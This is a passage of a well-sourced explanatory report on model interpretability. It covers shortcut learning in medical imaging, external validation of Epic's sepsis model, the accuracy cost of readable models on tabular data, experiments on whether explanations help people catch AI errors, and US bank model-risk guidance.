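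The models did well on held-back images from this dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region. These models also did well on held-back images but poorly on the other dataset.

Testing at new hospitals thus showed that something was wrong, but not what. Saliency maps suggested some answers, often highlighting the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. To check, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended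 to be in the positive ones, also raised the odds sharply.

Nobody could have found these shortcuts by reading the networks, and simpler models did not help. One, a logistic regression on 1,024 features computed by a neural network, lost as much performance on new data. The study's published version covered hundreds of models, and Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that their design mattered little compared with the data.

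DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their evidence better supports requiring that somebody search for shortcuts first. The saliency maps suggested possible shortcuts, but the swaps confirmed them. Another way to find shortcuts is to examine the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each check for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The models could do this using sharpness and contrast in one popular public dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. Developers can run this check before they train a diagnostic model.

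Tests at a second hospital can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that relied partly on recognising men could do fairly well in both.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that warns doctors which patients are at risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

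Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, independently tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%), according to a summary by the US health institute NHLBI. It still raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those alerts was correct.

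The two sets of results conflict partly because they measure different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely when sepsis began. An outcome test is less reliable when it defines the outcome imprecisely.

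The first version of the sepsis model was a logistic regression, which is a readable kind of model, so it was opaque to hospitals mainly because it was proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions the use of antibiotics as a feature as a possible cause of the model's poor results. A doctor reading the list of features might have spotted this problem, because patients usually get antibiotics once somebody already suspects an infection, when a warning is of little use. But reading the model would not have shown that it missed 67% of cases, which outcome testing found three years after its release.

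Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. It is harder to follow than the first version, but it performed better on every measure at every site when Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first version.

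These results still depend heavily on where and how people test the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alerts. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same patients, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

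### One flaw in hundreds of hospitals

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. A flaw in the model can affect patients in all these hospitals at once, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital's diagnostic model has a 1% chance of turning out to have a serious flaw this year. If every hospital uses a different model and the flaws are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten claims in both cases, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer.

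Buying from several vendors reduces this risk but may not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini's point about separately written programs probably applies to models too, since models that learn from similar records can pick up the same shortcut. Training a model locally does not remove the risk either. When Dutta and colleagues' health system trained its own copy of the sepsis model, Epic still chose the inputs and the type of model. An insurer that could read its clients' models could check whether they rely on the same patterns, but if the models are opaque, it may find out only when clients file claims at the same time.

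Sharing a model also has advantages. Hundreds of hospitals can collect test cases much faster than one, and the vendor can correct a flaw for everyone. But the correction helps only users who install it. More than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### What reading a model cannot establish

Bertolino and Strigini distinguish between evidence that software has no faults and evidence that it rarely fails. Reading and checking a program can provide the first kind. A program with a 99% chance of having no dangerous faults has at least a 99% chance of never failing dangerously, however long it runs. Testing alone could not support that claim for a system installed in a million cars.

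However, confidence that a program is correct doesn't show how often it would fail if it did have a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. One realistic test would have exposed it, so testing is worthwhile even when reviewers are almost sure that a program is correct.

A model that predicts human behaviour or disease cannot realistically be free of faults. A scorecard for loans will be wrong about some applicants, because nothing in their files fully determines who will repay. An assessor who reads the scorecard can confirm that missed payments count against applicants, as they should, but can learn only from outcomes whether 2% or 12% of the accepted applicants default.

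A reader can also overlook a pattern that is wrong but plausible. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the same records had made a harmful condition look slightly less harmful than it is, the rule would still have linked the condition to higher risk, as doctors expected, and a doctor would probably have approved it.

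## How much accuracy is lost by requiring a model people can read?

Reading a model can expose faults that outcome tests miss, such as the asthma rule for pneumonia patients. But if readable models are less accurate, a bank or hospital that insists on one will make more bad loans or miss more diagnoses. Researchers have disagreed for 25 years about how much accuracy is lost. The loss seems to be close to zero for some common problems and very large for others.

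### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, thought the loss was usually substantial. He wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and called this conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, at least for tabular data with noisy outcomes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she argues that Breiman compared complex models with needlessly weak simple ones, mainly linear regressions and trees built with a 1984 method that never revises its early choices. For example, the risk that a released prisoner will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, which an additive model can represent but a linear one cannot.

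Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection with Breiman at the time. He reported that all models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The dispute matters because companies often defend opaque models with post-hoc explanations. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should use interpretable models instead. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its readers don't know which.

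This is a strong objection to imitating a whole model with a small tree. It has less force against a counterfactual, which is narrow and easy to check. (Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is a different one, that the smallest change is not the same for everybody.)

One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules together had error rates similar to COMPAS's. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it themselves, and some may not know it is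 missing.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so the comparison provides little evidence about neural networks. Still, the courts were paying for a complicated product that was no more accurate than three rules they could have used for free.

### The set of almost equally good models

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from an observation that Breiman also made. For many datasets, a large number of very different models are almost equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class whose error is within a small margin θ of the best:

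error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If the best model misclassifies 27% of loan applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 28% or fewer.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple one nearby, meaning that the two make similar predictions. For example, a tree about five questions deep can often approximate a much deeper one. Let δ be the greatest distance from any complex model to its nearest simple one. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the Rashomon set, the simple model nearest its centre lies in the ball and therefore in the set. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

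The argument shows only that such models exist, and finding one can take a lot of computation. It also fails if the set is small or if no simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex ones.

### Why noise makes the set larger

An outcome is noisy when the features do not settle it. Two borrowers with identical files may end up differently because one of them loses a job. A small calculation shows how this brings models closer together. Suppose model A would be wrong about 5% of borrowers and model B about 10% if nothing unexpected happened, but chance events reverse the outcome for 20% of borrowers. Each model is now also wrong when it would have been right and chance intervened:

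- **Model A:** 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 23%
- **Model B:** 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 26%

The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to three. If chance reversed 40% of outcomes, the gap would shrink to one point, and a Rashomon set with a θ of one point would include both A and B.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how noise also leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model that fits the training data well is more likely to perform poorly on new cases. An analyst who tests on held-back data will notice this and move to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. A larger share of the models in that class are nearly as accurate as the best one, which makes it more likely that an even simpler class also contains an accurate model.

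They confirmed this last pattern on 19 datasets. When they added noise to four real datasets, the trees that performed best on held-out data became shallower. Their proofs cover only particular kinds of noise and model, so they give an analyst a reason to look for a simple model but no guarantee of finding one.

### Why the argument weakens for images and language

Labels in image recognition have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Noise therefore does little to narrow the lead of very complex networks over simpler models, and Rudin accepts that such networks dominate image and language tasks. Even when the outcome is noisy, such as whether a patient survives five years, no scorecard of pixel values comes close to matching a network if the input is a scan.

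One exception is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Almost any method does well on it because the digits look so different from one another. Rudin also reports that image networks that compare parts of a picture with training examples have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though these networks are readable only in a looser sense than a scorecard is.

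The role of noise also helps explain why post-hoc imitation is hard. A trained model always gives the same score to the same loan file, so imitating it is a noise-free task, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out. A small tree may predict defaults as well as a large network and still imitate that network poorly.

### Benchmarks that support Rudin

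In 2018, FICO released credit data for a competition in which entrants had to train an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues have since tried many methods on these data, which describe each borrower with 23 features. Boosted trees predicted 72.3% of outcomes correctly, and an eight-layer neural network predicted 72.2%. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%, an additive model with 11 features 72.4%, and logistic regression 73.1%. The highest score, 73.8%, came from a two-layer additive model that its designers consider interpretable. Most results varied by about two points between test samples, so none of these differences means much.

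This is good evidence that the loss can be close to zero, but the data suit simple models. The outcomes are very noisy, and one of the 23 features is called ExternalRiskEstimate. If another model produced that number by condensing part of a borrower's history, the seven-leaf tree is simple partly because some of the complexity is in the other model. The neural network in FinRegLab's tests used several hundred features, and a result from 23 may not hold for data with that many.

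*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, tuning every method and carrying out 68,500 runs. It found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This contradicts the belief that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but interpretable models may still be less accurate on some datasets.

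The loss of accuracy also depends on which readable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. It ranked them only against each other, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. For predicting amounts, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a formula clearly did best, while plain linear models did worst. An insurer that tries only linear regression to predict claim costs will therefore probably overestimate how much accuracy it must lose to have a readable model. For yes/no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage, but there was no stable ranking.

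### Datasets on which simple models fail

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports much larger losses on some tables of data. Each score below is a measure of accuracy averaged over all the possible answers, where 1 is perfect. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
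| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

Logistic regression is nearly as accurate as XGBoost on credit risk but far less accurate on the other three. This fits the argument about noise, because chance affects whether a borrower repays much more than it affects the type of forest on a plot of land. The decision tree regains most of the lost accuracy for cars and forests, which suggests that logistic regression did badly there mainly because it relies on straight lines. However, a tree that accurate may be too large to read.

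Some of the apparent progress in making readable models accurate comes from defining "readable" loosely. Elhadri and colleagues, for example, call their neural network fully interpretable because short rules describe its internal features. The network scores 0.878 on forests, but its average prediction about a forest uses 115 of those features.

### The newest models for tabular data

The strongest recent challenge to Rudin comes from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies a table of past cases, and the model predicts the outcomes of new ones without further training.

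A benchmark called TabArena makes it possible to follow their progress. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and measured how far each method fell short of the best one. A gap of 10% means that the best method's error on a dataset was, on average, 10% lower. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) is the developer's report on a foundation model released in September 2026, and it gives newer figures for the same datasets:

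| Method | Readable? | Gap in 2025 | Gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | – | 7.0% |
| RealMLP, a neural network | No | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | No | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 14.4% | Not given |
| Random forest | No | 14.9% | Not given |
| Linear models | Yes | 30.6% | Not given |

In 2025, explainable boosting machines were slightly better than random forests, so an opaque model was not always more accurate. But RealMLP's rating implied that it would beat explainable boosting machines in about five comparisons out of six. The best methods have since improved, which has widened the gap between them and the older opaque methods. If the gap for explainable boosting machines grew in the same proportion, it is now about 22%.

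The 22% gap is usually less serious than it sounds. For yes/no outcomes, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC, so if the best model has an AUC of 0.80, a model with a 22% gap has an AUC of about 0.74. If the best model has an AUC of 0.999 and another has 0.997, the gap is 67%, although few users would notice the difference. Prior Labs makes a similar point about two datasets in the benchmark that models solve almost perfectly, one of which covers company bankruptcies.

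TabArena also splits its data at random, which hides the effects of distribution shift. A second benchmark includes tests on later cases or on cases from a new group, such as another hospital. Extensively tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on those tests overall, though TabPFN-3.5 matched them when Prior Labs left out the largest tables.

Results for its predecessor, TabPFN-3, also vary with the data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a small diabetes dataset and XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference well within the variation between runs. On eICU, a set of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored 0.759 and XGBoost scored 0.792.

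These results weaken Rudin's claim that neural networks cannot improve much on noisy tabular problems. They do not refute the Rashomon argument, because the benchmarks mix noisy datasets with others where complexity should help. Prior Labs' tables include no readable models, so they do not show how much a lender would gain on a typical loan portfolio.

### What a small gain is worth

The Rashomon argument by definition allows a simple model to be worse than the best model by up to θ. Losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but 10,000 in a million.

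Suppose a bank makes 100,000 loans a year, 5% of the borrowers default, and each default costs £6,000. If a more accurate model prevented one in 20 of these defaults without reducing the number of loans, the bank would have 250 fewer defaults and save £1.5 million a year. A lender making 1,000 loans a year would save £15,000, which might not cover the cost of validating an opaque model.

A model can achieve a higher AUC without saving the bank any money. For example, it may rank very safe applicants more precisely, but the bank would have lent to all of them anyway. Better predictions change lending decisions only for applicants near the pass mark.

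Benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they also may not measure one benefit of readable models. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the methods differed by at most 1% on a given dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more. This is a good reason to build a readable model first, but the team could then have trained an opaque one on the corrected data.

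### Where the loss is small and where it is large

The loss is probably near zero when an organisation uses a few dozen meaningful features to predict what people will do, such as default on a loan or reoffend. The loss is often noticeable for larger tables in which many features interact, and when the model predicts an amount and the only readable candidate is linear. For photographs, scans, speech and free text, the loss is usually too large for a scorecard to be a realistic alternative.

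A single industry can fall into more than one of these categories. A hospital might predict readmissions with a scorecard and still need a neural network to read X-rays. A lender moves from an easy case for readable models to a hard one when it starts using the text of customers' bank transactions.

### Measuring the loss on an organisation's own data

Rudin and colleagues recommend training opaque models first, to find out what accuracy is achievable, and then trying to match it with modern readable methods. The first step is also an easy way to test whether the second is likely to succeed. According to Semenova and colleagues, if several very different methods score about the same on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. If one method scores far higher than the others, the search is less likely to succeed.

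The readable candidates should include at least an additive model and an optimised tree, and the opaque ones should now include a tabular foundation model. The organisation should choose the best of each kind on one set of held-back cases and compare the two on another, because the top score among many models is often partly due to chance. The second set should consist of the most recent cases or come from a different site.

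Suppose a bank tests its two finalists on the same 10,000 loans. Only the opaque model is right about 420 of them, and only the readable model is right about 340. The estimated loss and its 95% margin of error are

(420 − 340) ÷ 10,000 = 0.8 percentage points

1.96 × √(420 + 340) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The true loss is therefore probably between 0.3 and 1.3 points. With 1,000 loans and the same proportions, the margin of error would be 1.7 points, and the bank could not tell whether it was losing any accuracy. The bank should also look at the 420 loans the readable model got wrong. If many of them share a feature, adding one curve or interaction may recover much of the lost accuracy.

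A company that buys a model usually needs the vendor's help to compare its accuracy with that of an interpretable one. In 2018 Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A hospital or bank can ask the vendor for those figures before signing a contract.

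## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

A company that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy often promises that a person will check the model's decisions before they take effect. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight for high-risk systems. The insurer described earlier, for example, might have an adjuster read the claims agent's reasons and decide whether to approve each refusal. This protects claimants only if the adjuster stops mistaken refusals, and in most experiments explanations have done little to help people catch a system's mistakes.

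### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation can improve people's decisions overall while making them worse at catching the system's errors. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI adviser that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data it used. The extra information led people to follow correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%).

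In 1,000 cases, 750 pieces of advice would be correct and 250 wrong, so the extra information would have these effects:

- **Correct advice followed:** 750 × (0.774 − 0.678) = 72 more cases
- **Errors caught:** 250 × (0.438 − 0.354) = 21 fewer cases

People make 51 more correct decisions with the extra information, but they would do better without it if missing an error is more than about 3.4 times (72 ÷ 21) as harmful as rejecting good advice. That could easily be the case in a high-liability industry.

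A trial therefore has to report results for wrong advice separately, which some trials cannot do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice it tested was correct.

### Seeing how a simple model works

Readable models do not solve the problem either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model worked. The simpler of its two versions was

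price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This formula ignores bedrooms, so it prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, at about $1.5 million. In three of the experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this error less than people who could not. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the workings would stay closer to the model's price 56–61% of the time. The effect is small, but risk plans assume that seeing a model's workings helps people correct its errors.

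Seeing the simple formula helped people predict the model's output, but they corrected it less, most likely because the numbers distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a warning about the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent in the experiment where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. A lender could copy both measures cheaply, though the participants were members of the public working with one kind of model.

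### Clinicians and biased models

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 medical staff to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, the staff were right 73% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray the model relied on.

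The researchers also trained models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the heatmaps runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may help somewhat but are very unlikely to reverse the whole loss in accuracy.

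*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a trial in which saliency heatmaps also added little. The 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Explanations written by language models

A written argument might be more useful than a heatmap because a reader can look for the step that fails. Three trials from 2026 tested this.

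In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its answers. The trial was small, with about 20 people per group, judging by its percentages.

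*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that participants could not easily solve themselves. Each group had 25 people, who each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw an argument for each answer, and another saw arguments for and against it.

| Trial | Explanation | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice caught |
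|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | None | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| | Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 70% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | None | 63% | 28% |
| | Model's reasons | 89% | 48% |
| Palod and colleagues | None | 61% | 47% |
| | Argument for | 75% | 42% |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The LSAT trial is the clearest evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. The explanations may have helped because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

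The radiologists' gain is harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's reasoning helped doctors find errors, but doctors who saw it rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They differed mainly in following correct advice more often. They also got better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The group with reasoning still did better after statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy.

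Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their study is too small to establish this. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a difference of 14 points in the last column. Presenting both sides looks promising but needs a larger trial.

### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference.

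Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Companies usually buy a model because it outperforms their staff, and that is when a reviewer is least likely to improve on it.

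The average may understate how much explanations help. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answers as they went along. Where people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference.

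If feedback is what matters, explanations should be more useful to a radiologist who sees biopsy results within days than to a loan officer, who may wait years to see a default.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Pilots are susceptible too. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), one of eight airline pilots working without AI diverted to a particular airport without considering its traffic. When an AI recommended that airport, three to six of eight did so, depending on the version of the AI.

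Experts may lose their advantage over lay people when a system gives written reasons for its suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that wrong suggestions generally misled tutors less than lay people, but the difference was not significant when the suggestions came with reasoning alone.

Explanations can fail to expose mistakes partly because a good argument for a wrong answer can look just like a good argument for a right one. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources reduced over-reliance, as did inconsistencies within the wrong explanations. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people inspect the sources.

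People may lack the time to catch a system's mistakes. Suppose an adjuster needs 12 minutes to decide a claim from the file, but only two to read the agent's letter and reasons. In an eight-hour day, the adjuster can decide 40 claims or read 240 letters. If the insurer expects 240, the adjuster can judge only whether each letter sounds right. A useful explanation makes checking a decision faster than redoing the work, for example by pointing to the policy clause and the page of the plumber's report. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve the joint performance of people and AI because they do not let people verify the answer.

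In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people verified AI answers faster, with no overall loss of accuracy, when they saw either relevant passages from the source document or a language model's explanation. However, the explanations also recommended a verdict, which led people to miss errors. Insurers could therefore show adjusters the relevant evidence without a recommendation. Forcing people to slow down is less promising. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), measures such as withholding the direct answer reduce over-reliance, but they often take time and do not reliably help people tell good advice from bad.

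An explanation must also give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task the explanations added little to what readers could see for themselves.

The type of error matters too. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether consumers could spot mistakes in credit decisions. Its *Credit where credit is due* reports that the effect of an explanation depended on whether the data or the algorithm's logic was at fault. Listing the data used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. An applicant with a wrongly recorded missed payment might therefore be less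 likely to notice the error when shown a full list of the data used.

### Reviewing one case and validating a model

These experiments concern people who review single cases. Explanations have a better record when developers and validators use them to look for faults that affect many cases. For example, the formula that distracted participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also showed the researchers that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they tested it on apartments with too many bathrooms.

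*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. A doctor looking at one patient might find that reasonable, since the visit does suggest that the patient is dying. A validator would ask what happens to the predictions if the hospital changes its visiting arrangements.

Validators can spend days on one suspicious pattern, test it by changing inputs, and correct it for every future patient. But the evidence that they succeed is mostly published discoveries like this one, which don't show how often validators study an explanation and miss the fault. Measuring that would require controlled trials of validators.

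### Regulators' doubts about human review

Officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, have questioned whether a "human in the loop" who checks individual outputs is enough for generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, May 2026). Industry participants have also told the Bank that checking individual outputs is failing as firms use more AI (Jakubowski, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, February 2026).

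A rough calculation supports these doubts. Suppose an insurer's agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and adjusters behave like the participants who received explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They would catch 18 of the 50 errors and overrule 215 of the 950 correct decisions. Adjusters would probably overrule such an accurate agent less often, but they might then catch even fewer errors.

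Making a manager accountable doesn't catch errors either, but it gives the manager a reason to find out how many get through. The insurer could measure this by secretly adding 100 claims with known errors to the adjusters' normal work. If the adjusters catch 40, they probably catch between 30% and 50% of such errors overall, so the insurer should assume in its risk file that at least half of the agent's errors of that kind will reach claimants.

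## What must lenders and insurers be able to explain?

Lenders and insurers owe explanations to their supervisors and to their customers. A supervisor wants to know whether a model is sound across all its decisions, while a refused applicant is usually entitled only to the reasons for that refusal. A lender can satisfy either without satisfying the other. A well-documented model may still produce refusal letters with the wrong reasons, and an accurate letter doesn't show that the model will work in a recession.

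### US guidance on bank models

US bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. The bank then considers how much business depends on the model and what the model is used for. A neural network used to target advertisements may therefore need less scrutiny than a short scorecard used to decide on billions of dollars of mortgages.

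Validators normally check whether a model's design makes sense as well as whether its predictions prove accurate. With a linear model, they can check whether each weight fits what economists know about borrowers. The agencies accept that studying the theory is not always practical, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better. A bank could compare its neural network with an additive model on the same loans. Agreement between the two would be reassuring, but both could have learned the same mistake from the same records.

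When a bank buys a model, the agencies recognise that the vendor may withhold code, data or methods. They still regard it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to keep checking its results.

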